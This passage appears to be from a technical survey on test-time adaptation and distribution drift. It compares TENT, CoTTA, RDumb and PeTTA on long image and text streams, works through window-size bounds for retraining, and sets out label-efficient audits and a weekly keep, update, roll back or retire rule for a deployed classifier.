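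But a model can avoid collapse without benefiting from training. On CCC, all four fixed-teacher versions did worse than a model that only recomputed its batch statistics, which scored 27.3%. RDumb scored 37.0% on CCC and 41.7% on the repeated ImageNet-C stream, beating every fixed-teacher version on both. The fixed teacher also lowered CoTTA's score on ImageNet-C by 17.4 points, at least over 20 passes.

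A high learning rate can damage the student even when its labels come from a fixed teacher. At ten times the default rate, CoTTA's accuracy with a fixed teacher fell from 68.3% to 51.9% on repeated CIFAR-10-C, below the frozen model's 56.5%. With an averaged teacher it fell to 10.3%, which is what guessing would give.

These papers also disagree about PeTTA and RDumb. Their accuracies on CCC, where the frozen model scores about 17%, are:

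| Results from | RDumb | PeTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Press and colleagues | 38.9 | – |
| Hoang and colleagues | 25 | 36 |
| Lim and colleagues | 39.4 | 22.6 |
| Sójka and colleagues | 37.0 | 13.4 |

Hoang and colleagues describe RDumb as resetting after every 1,000 images, whereas Press and colleagues reset it after every 1,000 steps of 64 images each. If Hoang and colleagues' code matches their description, RDumb had only about 16 steps between resets, far fewer than the 200 it needs to adapt fully. PeTTA's poor results in the later papers may also be due to different settings. Either way, the later papers did not replicate PeTTA's lead over RDumb.

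### A stream without collapse

Guha Majumdar and Saha report no collapse in a stream of 256 batches from CIFAR-10-C. They applied six severe corruptions for 32 batches each, then repeated the first two, without resetting the model. TENT's accuracy rose from 74.4% in the first block of Gaussian noise to 76.4% in the second, and from 86.5% to 86.7% for motion blur.

The batches in this stream probably held 64 images each, which would put the whole stream at about 16,000 images. The paper doesn't give the batch size, but every accuracy in its table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 2,048, which is 32 batches of 64. The batch size of 200 from its main experiment doesn't fit these accuracies.

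Sójka and colleagues ran TENT for much longer on the same dataset, with a frozen model that has the same accuracy at this severity:

| | Guha Majumdar and Saha | Sójka and colleagues | Press and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C | CCC |
| Steps | 256 | about 47,000 | about 117,000 |
| Batch size | probably 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Order of corruptions | Six blocks, then two again | All 15, repeated 20 times | Smooth transitions between pairs |
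| TENT's result | No decline | 20.1%, against 56.5% frozen | Below the frozen model at every level |

Stream length most likely explains the different results. A stream of 256 steps ends soon after the point where ETA reached its best accuracy on held-out corruptions. Sójka and colleagues found that training with an averaged teacher began to do harm after two or three passes, which is thousands of steps. Differences in learning rate may also contribute. Guha Majumdar and Saha used Adam with a rate of 0.001, while Press and colleagues ran TENT with plain gradient descent at 0.00025, and these rates aren't directly comparable.

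Batch size also matters, because smaller batches give noisier statistics and lead to more updates for the same number of images. With batches of 10 instead of 64, CoTTA's accuracy over 20 passes of ImageNet-C fell from 52.8% to 3.8%.

The repeated corruptions in the 256-batch stream are also weaker evidence than they seem. The method that only recomputes batch statistics scored exactly 72.46% both times Gaussian noise appeared, as it would if the images were the same. TENT's 2-point gain may therefore come partly from having already trained on those images.

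### Text models and the order of tasks

Most long-stream tests use images, but *CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested text models on sequences of 7 and 11 tasks. Nearly all the tasks are question answering, with noisy questions, several languages and different sources. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over six sequences, was 54.2% without adaptation, 26.8% with TENT, 39.1% with CoTTA, 52.1% with SAR and 55.9% with the paper's own method.

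TENT's scores depended heavily on the order of the tasks. On three orders of the same 11 tasks, it scored 36.0%, 19.7% and 8.3%. With a model given extra training for robustness, it scored 39.1%, 23.1% and 55.9% on the same orders, so the worst order for one model was the best for the other.

On a separate sequence of sentiment-classification tasks, Liu and colleagues report that their method was 2.5 points more accurate than no adaptation and 4.3 points more accurate than SAR, so SAR must have done about 1.8 points worse than no adaptation. Their method uses an averaged teacher but restores randomly chosen teacher weights to their original values. Without that restoration, its average on question answering fell to 47.6%, well below the unadapted model's. For these text models, no adaptation worked better than any of the established methods, and the new method improved on it only slightly.

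### What each choice gives up

| Choice | What the operator gives up | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Any gain from the new inputs | The data move beyond what the original model can handle |
| Fixed teacher | The ability to move far from the original model | The original model's labels become poor, or the learning rate is too high |
| Periodic reset | Everything learned since the last reset | Collapse comes before the next reset, or adaptation takes longer than the interval |
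| Triggered reset | Simplicity, and part of what the model has learned | Errors grow without concentrating predictions on a few classes |

Leaving a model frozen is sometimes better than adapting it. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's main experiment, TENT was less accurate than the frozen model in 6 of 75 conditions. All six were mild corruptions on which the frozen model was already at least 90% accurate, and TENT lost at most about one percentage point. A triggered reset would miss a model that swaps two equally common classes, because the frequencies of its predicted classes would stay the same.

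The first three of these safeguards against feedback (no adaptation, a fixed teacher and a periodic reset) all depend on the original model remaining useful. The image streams favour them because CCC holds the frozen model's accuracy nearly constant and the repeated streams keep returning to the same corruptions. Under gradual shift, the data may instead move steadily away from the source. On Kumar and colleagues' rotating digits, gradual self-training did far better than the frozen classifier. A fixed teacher would have supplied the frozen classifier's labels at the end, and a full reset at that point would have removed most of the benefit of the gradual steps. For such data, the operator can reset to a recent checkpoint that has passed a check rather than to the original weights.

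For the image streams, periodic resets are the safest starting point. They have only one setting, work across a wide range of values for it, and have performed well in several independent comparisons. Triggered partial resets scored higher in the paper that introduced them, but they have more settings, and no one has independently replicated the result yet.

### A test before deployment

The length of the test should depend on the number of updates as well as on calendar time. In the weekly example, 10,000 inputs make about 156 batches of 64, so 20 weeks produce about 3,100 updates. Batches of 10 would produce 20,000 updates in the same period. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 steps, which would be about every six weeks with batches of 64, and adapting again after each reset could take more than a week.

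1. **Set the stream length.** Run at least as many updates as the model will make before its next planned replacement, and preferably several times as many. Use the same batch size, learning rate and mixture of classes as in deployment.
2. **Bring conditions back.** Replay stored data in time order, then return to earlier conditions with fresh inputs. Compare accuracy on the first and last visits to each condition. Repeat the run with other orders and judge the method by its worst result.
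3. **Run the baselines on the same inputs.** Include the frozen model, a model that only recomputes its batch statistics (if the network has such layers) and a version with periodic resets. If the adapting model can't beat them, its training isn't worth the risk.
4. **Log class frequencies and entropy together.** Falling entropy can accompany either success or collapse. It is more worrying if the adapting model also assigns more inputs to a few classes while the frozen model does not. The size of the weights is a poor alarm, because Press and colleagues found that it grew sharply only after accuracy had already collapsed.
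5. **Fix a rollback rule in advance.** One measure is the effective number of classes, $e^{H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted class frequencies. Ten equally common classes give 10, but if 91% of inputs go to one class and 1% to each of the others, the result is 1.6. The operator might roll back when this number falls below 80% of the frozen model's on the same 2,000 inputs, after checking how often healthy runs cross that line.
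6. **Test the rollback itself.** Raise the learning rate tenfold to provoke a collapse and confirm that the rule responds in time. The rollback must restore the student, the teacher, the normalisation statistics and the optimiser's state, and clear any stored inputs. Otherwise, the damaged parts can corrupt the restored ones.
7. **Keep checking a few true labels after deployment.** Class frequencies and entropy can both look normal while the model confuses two classes.

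## Using a small number of labels to update and to check

In the doubling example, where larger and larger groups of positives cross the boundary, self-training never recovers because the inputs at $-0.8$ keep getting wrong pseudo-labels. But if the operator labels 100 random inputs at the start, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one is a positive at $-0.8$. A classifier that fits those labels with zero ramp loss then classifies every input correctly, at that step and all later ones.

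Labels also reveal concept shift that unlabelled inputs don't show. If two classes swap labels, a classifier that used to be perfect will get all of the first ten labelled examples wrong.

Using a small number of labels to update and check a classifier only works if the labels are independent of the classifier. The operator should choose the inputs at random, and the people who label them shouldn't see the classifier's predictions. If they do, they may accept some of its mistakes, which then get back into the training data. The operator can use the same labels for both checking and updating if they score the current classifier on the labels before training on them.

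### How far back to train

An operator who pools fresh labels with older ones must choose how far back to go. Let $r$ be the number of recent labelled examples in the training window. Let $\delta$ now be the drift per example, the most that any classifier's average loss can change between one labelled example and the next. Let $d$ be the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier with nine features, $d$ is 10.

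A classifier's average loss on the window can differ from its current loss for two reasons. The sample is finite, which causes an error of order $\sqrt{d/r}$ for the whole family at once. The examples are also about $r/2$ steps old on average, which adds up to $r\delta/2$. Training picks the classifier that looks best on the window. In the worst case, the window flatters that classifier and makes the truly best one look bad, so both errors count twice. Ignoring the constant on the sampling term, the chosen classifier's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

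$$\sqrt{\frac dr}+r\delta .$$

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$r^*=\left(\frac{d}{4\delta^2}\right)^{1/3},\qquad\text{where the sum is}\qquad 3\left(\frac{d\,\delta}{4}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With $d=10$ and $\delta=0.00001$, the best window is about 2,900 examples and the sum is about 0.09. Halving or doubling the window raises the sum by less than 15%. Hanneke and Yang leave out the 4, which makes the window 1.6 times as long and the sum only 6% higher. If the drift rate varies but is known, the operator replaces $r\delta$ with the total drift over the last $r$ examples and chooses a new window at every step.

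In the weekly example, the average loss can change by up to 0.014 a week, so $\delta$ depends on how many labels the operator buys:

| Labels a week | Best window | Window in weeks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 5.0 | 0.21 |
| 400 | 1,260 | 3.1 | 0.13 |
| 1,400 | 2,900 | 2.1 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 10,800 | 1.1 | 0.05 |

Halving the sum takes eight times as many labels. The window and the sum also depend on the hidden constant in the sampling term. If that term is $4\sqrt{d/r}$, the window for $\delta=0.00001$ grows to 7,400 and the sum to 0.22.

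For a large neural network, the bound is usually vacuous. With $d$ equal to a million, the sum is about 4. An operator can still use the bound by freezing the network and retraining only a small part of it. If the operator adjusts only the alarm threshold, then $d=1$, the update needs about 1,400 labels, and the sum is 0.04. However, the sum only measures the distance from the best classifier in the family, and even the best threshold for an outdated score may perform badly.

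### What the theory assumes about the drift

The earliest results cover easier problems. Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, let the distribution of inputs drift while the correct rule stayed fixed. His error bound falls as $d/t$ over the first $t$ examples and then settles at order $d^{2/3}\delta^{1/2}$. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, fixed the distribution of inputs and let the correct rule change. Their method picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recent examples.

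Helmbold and Long also assume that labels contain no noise. This reduces the sampling error, which is roughly $d/r$ instead of $\sqrt{d/r}$ when some rule fits the recent data almost perfectly. Minimising $d/r+r\delta$ gives an error of order $\sqrt{d\delta}$, which matches the bound they prove up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove that no method can beat this order for linear classifiers or axis-aligned boxes.

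Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, allow noisy labels and let inputs and labels drift together, by at most $\delta$ per example in total variation. To stay within $\epsilon$ of the best classifier, a learner can tolerate drift of order $\epsilon^3/d$, again apart from a logarithm, and no learner can tolerate more. Solving for $\epsilon$ gives an excess error of order $(d\delta)^{1/3}$, the same rate as the window calculation. If a fixed rule produces the labels without noise, the tolerable drift is of order $\epsilon^2/d$, which is 20 times faster than with noise when $\epsilon=0.05$.

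Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, keep this rate but replace total variation with the discrepancy, which the window calculation above also uses. The discrepancy can be much smaller than total variation. If a tenth of the inputs move by 0.1 each week, total variation can be 0.1 a week, while the discrepancy is at most 0.014. An operator with 400 labels a week who used total variation would train on about 340 examples instead of 1,260, and the sum would be 0.26 instead of 0.13.

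All of these methods need to know $\delta$ in advance. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) removes that requirement. The algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example and keeps doubling it. Before each doubling, it compares the latest $r$ examples with the latest $2r$ and finds the classifier whose error rate differs most between them. It stops when that difference is more than four times the sampling error.

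For two classes, one round of training can find this difference. The procedure flips the labels of the newer half of the $2r$ examples, then trains a classifier on all of them. A classifier that does well on this mixture is right about the old data and wrong about the new data, which is evidence of drift. If the best classifier gets 45% of each half wrong after the flip, its error rates on the original labels are 45% for the old half and 55% for the new half. Finding the exact best classifier is computationally hard for many families, but Mazzetto and Upfal show that a good approximation is enough.

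Their guarantee matches the best window to within a constant factor, assuming independent examples. It also improves when drift reverses. In one of their examples, the labels in two small regions flip back and forth, so every step has the same amount of drift but the data never move far from where they started. Their method can keep all the old labels in this case, while a method that is given only $\delta$ discards some that are still useful.

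The constant factor is a serious problem at realistic sample sizes. With $d=10$, 95% confidence and a constant of 1 on the sampling term, the threshold stays above 0.5, the largest possible difference between the two windows, until $r$ reaches 4,096. An operator who collects 400 labels a week for 20 weeks would therefore get a window of 4,096 whatever the labels were. With unlimited labels and steady drift of 0.00001, the algorithm would stop at about 33,000 examples, 11 times the best window, and the sum would be four times its minimum. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) uses sampling bounds that depend on the data and can be tighter, but it estimates a distribution rather than training a classifier.

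With a few thousand labels, training models on several windows, such as 400, 800, 1,600 and 3,200 examples, and comparing them on newer labels is more practical. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) describes a method for such comparisons. It chooses how much past data to pool when estimating the difference between two models' current errors, then picks a model through a knockout tournament.

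### How many labels an audit needs

To estimate an error rate $p$ to within $\pm w$ with 95% confidence, an operator needs about

$$\frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{w^2}$$

independent random labels. At an error rate of 5%, an interval of plus or minus one percentage point takes about 1,800.

| Error rate | ±2 points | ±1 point | ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 460 | 1,800 | 7,300 |
| 10% | 860 | 3,500 | 13,800 |
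| 20% | 1,500 | 6,100 | 24,600 |

Auditing rare classes requires far more labels. If 1% of inputs are malicious, a random sample of 1,800 labeled inputs would contain only about 18 malicious ones. At a recall of 80%, the interval for recall would extend about 18 percentage points either way.

Labelling mistakes bias the measured error rate. If 2% of the labels are wrong at random, a classifier with a 5% error rate appears to have a 6.8% error rate. A constant bias matters little for detecting a trend, but a new team of labellers can change the bias, and that change can be mistaken for drift.

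Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed to estimate a classifier's error rate. Suppose the classifier is confident about 90% of inputs and wrong on 1% of those, and unsure about the other 10% and wrong on 41% of those. Its overall error rate is 5%. To estimate that rate, the operator samples each group separately and weights the two error rates by 0.9 and 0.1. About 740 labels, 480 from the confident group and 260 from the unsure one, give the same precision as 1,800 labels drawn at random from all inputs.

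The estimate stays unbiased even if confidence stops predicting accuracy. If the error rate in the confident group rises from 1% to 6%, the same 740 labels give an estimate centred on the true overall rate of 9.5%, with an interval of about 2 percentage points either way. An operator who labelled only unsure inputs would miss this rise.

Only the inputs on which two classifiers disagree affect the difference in their error rates. Suppose a retrained classifier disagrees with the deployed one on 600 of the week's 10,000 inputs. The operator labels 200 of these at random, and the new classifier is right on 150. With two classes, the old one must be right on the other 50. The new classifier's error rate is then lower by $0.06\times(0.75-0.25)=3$ points, plus or minus 0.7. Testing both on 400 random inputs drawn from the whole week would give a margin of error of more than 2 points.

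### Labels that arrive late

Late labels describe an earlier distribution. If labels take four weeks to arrive, the average ramp loss in the weekly example may have risen by up to 0.057 since the week the audit covers. When updating, this delay counts twice, for the same reason as before, and adds at most 0.113 to the sum. It doesn't change the best window, because it affects every window equally.

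Delay can also bias an audit, because some outcomes arrive sooner than others. Suppose a lender follows 400 loans, of which 20 will default. After three months, 10 have defaulted and 50 have been repaid in full. The default rate among these finished loans is 17%, but the true rate is 5%. The lender can avoid this bias by waiting until nearly all outcomes for a given week's loans are in, or by auditing an outcome that is known for every loan at the same age, such as whether the borrower missed a payment in the first three months.

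### Checking every week

An operator who tests for a rise in error every week, with a 5% false alarm rate each time, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that avoids this problem:

1. Before deployment, use labelled data to compute an upper bound on the classifier's error rate.
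2. Choose a tolerance, such as 2 percentage points.
3. After each new label or batch, compute a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment. This bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold simultaneously with a chosen probability.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below the chosen level, however often the operator checks the result. It works with any bounded loss and any kind of distribution drift, but it requires independent observations. It is also designed for labels that arrive late, in batches.

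The test can be slow because it averages over the whole deployment. Suppose the error rate starts at 5% and rises by half a point a week. With 400 labels a week, an upper bound of 6% and a tolerance of 2 points, the test would raise an alarm in about week 16, when the weekly error rate is already 13%. A late jump is even harder to detect. If the error rate stays at 5% for 40 weeks and then jumps to 15%, the average takes another ten weeks to reach 7%, even with unlimited labels.

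Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy: start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any test does. Such a scheme will eventually raise a false alarm, so the operator controls the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses a related scheme that, on average, detects larger rises in loss sooner.

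Many alarms compare two short windows of recent data, which suits sudden changes better than slow ones. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that small windows may miss gradual changes, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that most detectors leave the window size to the user. If the error rate starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point a week, detecting the difference between two consecutive weeks with 80% probability takes about 31,000 labels from each week. Detecting the difference between 5% at the start and 15% in week 20 takes about 140 from each, so the reference period should stay fixed.

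The baseline error rate should stay fixed after updates too. Suppose the operator allows a rise of 2 percentage points but measures it from the error rate of the latest version. Five successive versions, each 1.9 points worse than the one before, would take the error rate from 5% to 14.5% without triggering an alarm.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to reduce the number of labels that such a test needs. The simplest form of the method counts how often the second model disagrees with the deployed one on unlabelled inputs, then uses the labelled inputs to correct for the second model's mistakes. Suppose the two disagree on 6.8% of 10,000 unlabelled inputs. On 400 labelled inputs, they disagree 27 times, but the deployed model is wrong only 20 times. The correction is $(20-27)/400$,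 or $-1.75$ percentage points, so the estimated error rate of the deployed model is 5.05%.

This estimate is unbiased however bad the second model is, but its precision depends on how often that model is wrong. If the second model is wrong on 2% of inputs, independently of the deployed one, the interval shrinks from ±2.1 points to ±1.5. If it is wrong on 10%, the interval grows to ±3.0. Zhang and colleagues therefore weight the second model's contribution and adjust the weight over time. In tests that include image classification and language models, they report earlier and more accurate detection than with labels alone or with no labels.

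They also suggest using the deployed model as the second model. But this adds nothing if the model assigns hard labels and the operator monitors its error rate, because its predictions always match those labels.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Label-free methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. In average thresholded confidence, the operator uses old labelled data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of inputs below it equals the error rate. For example, if the error rate was 5% and 5% of the inputs had a confidence below 0.70, the threshold is 0.70. If 9% of next month's inputs fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 9%. The estimate is accurate only if the share of inputs below the threshold still equals the error rate as the data change, though the low-confidence inputs don't have to be the misclassified ones.

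They don't stay equal in the two-step example, where any threshold gives the same estimate after both steps but the true error rate goes from 0 to 100%. Test-time adaptation can also make them unequal. In the earlier example with the change in lighting, TENT can make every prediction confident while accuracy stays at 80%, and a threshold chosen before the adaptation would then give an estimated error rate near zero.

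Recent evidence is mixed on whether a model's confidence reveals a decline in its performance. Confidence moved with performance in Guan and Zhou's 2026 study of tissue images, but confidence-based methods largely missed the decline in Koebler and colleagues' 2025 test on rotating crescents. Zhang and colleagues object that label-free monitors with guarantees against false alarms rely on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to validate, and usually need many samples.

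A fall in confidence is therefore a good reason to buy extra labels, but steady confidence is a poor reason to skip an audit.

### Keep, update, roll back or retire

The weekly example needs two limits, which depend on what errors cost. Suppose the operator wants to act when the error rate reaches 8%, and could fall back on a simple fixed rule with an error rate of 12%. Every week, the operator does the following:

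1. **Label and score.** Label 400 random inputs and score the deployed version on them before training on any of them.
2. **Keep** the deployed version if it has at least four weeks of labels and the upper end of the 95% interval from the latest 1,600 is below 8%. A newer version has a wider interval, so keep it unless the lower end is above 8%.
3. **Find alternatives.** Otherwise, train a candidate on the latest 1,260 labels from before this week. Compare the candidate and each saved earlier version with the deployed one by labelling up to 200 of this week's disagreements for each pair.
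4. **Update** if the candidate wins by the largest margin and the interval for that margin excludes zero. **Roll back** if a saved version does. If no margin is clear, keep the deployed version for now and label more inputs.
5. **Retire** the classifier if even the best version has an error rate clearly above 12%. This decision is hard to reverse, so use an interval of 3.02 standard errors either way instead of 1.96, which allows for 20 weekly looks.

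If the error rate rises from 5% by half a point a week, this rule will typically trigger in week 6, when the weekly error rate is 8%, ten weeks earlier than the test on the average since deployment. If the error rate stays at 5%, the rule triggers by mistake in at most about 2% of 20-week deployments, and even then the replacement is used only if it does better in a comparison.

These invented results show each decision once:

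| Week | Errors of the deployed version | Interval | Best alternative | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 of 1,600 | 5.1% to 7.4% | Not needed | Keep |
| 6 | 116 of 1,600 | 6.0% to 8.5% | Candidate, better by 3.0 ± 0.7 points | Update |
| 12 | 48 of 400, after a faulty update in week 11 | 8.8% to 15.2% | Version from week 6, better by 6.0 ± 1.1 points | Roll back |
| 20 | 256 of 1,600 | 14.2% to 17.8% | Candidate, better by 0.5 ± 0.7 points | Retire |

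In week 20, the candidate's error rate is about 15.5%, and the wider interval runs from 12.5% to 18.5%. Even the lower end of that interval is above the fixed rule's error rate.

Rolling back works best after a faulty update or when earlier conditions return. Under steady drift in one direction, a saved version is usually more out of date than the deployed one. *Coupling Online-Offline Learning for Multi-distributional Data Streams* (Zhao, Cao and Wan, 2022) instead averages models kept from several earlier periods, giving more weight to those with lower losses on new labels. With the paper's step size, if two models start with equal weights and one makes 20 errors on 400 labels while the other makes 32, the first ends up with 88% of the weight.

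The operator can keep running a retired classifier without acting on its predictions. They can check the predictions against a small random sample of labels and put the classifier back into use if its error rate falls below the fixed rule's, as it might after a seasonal change.
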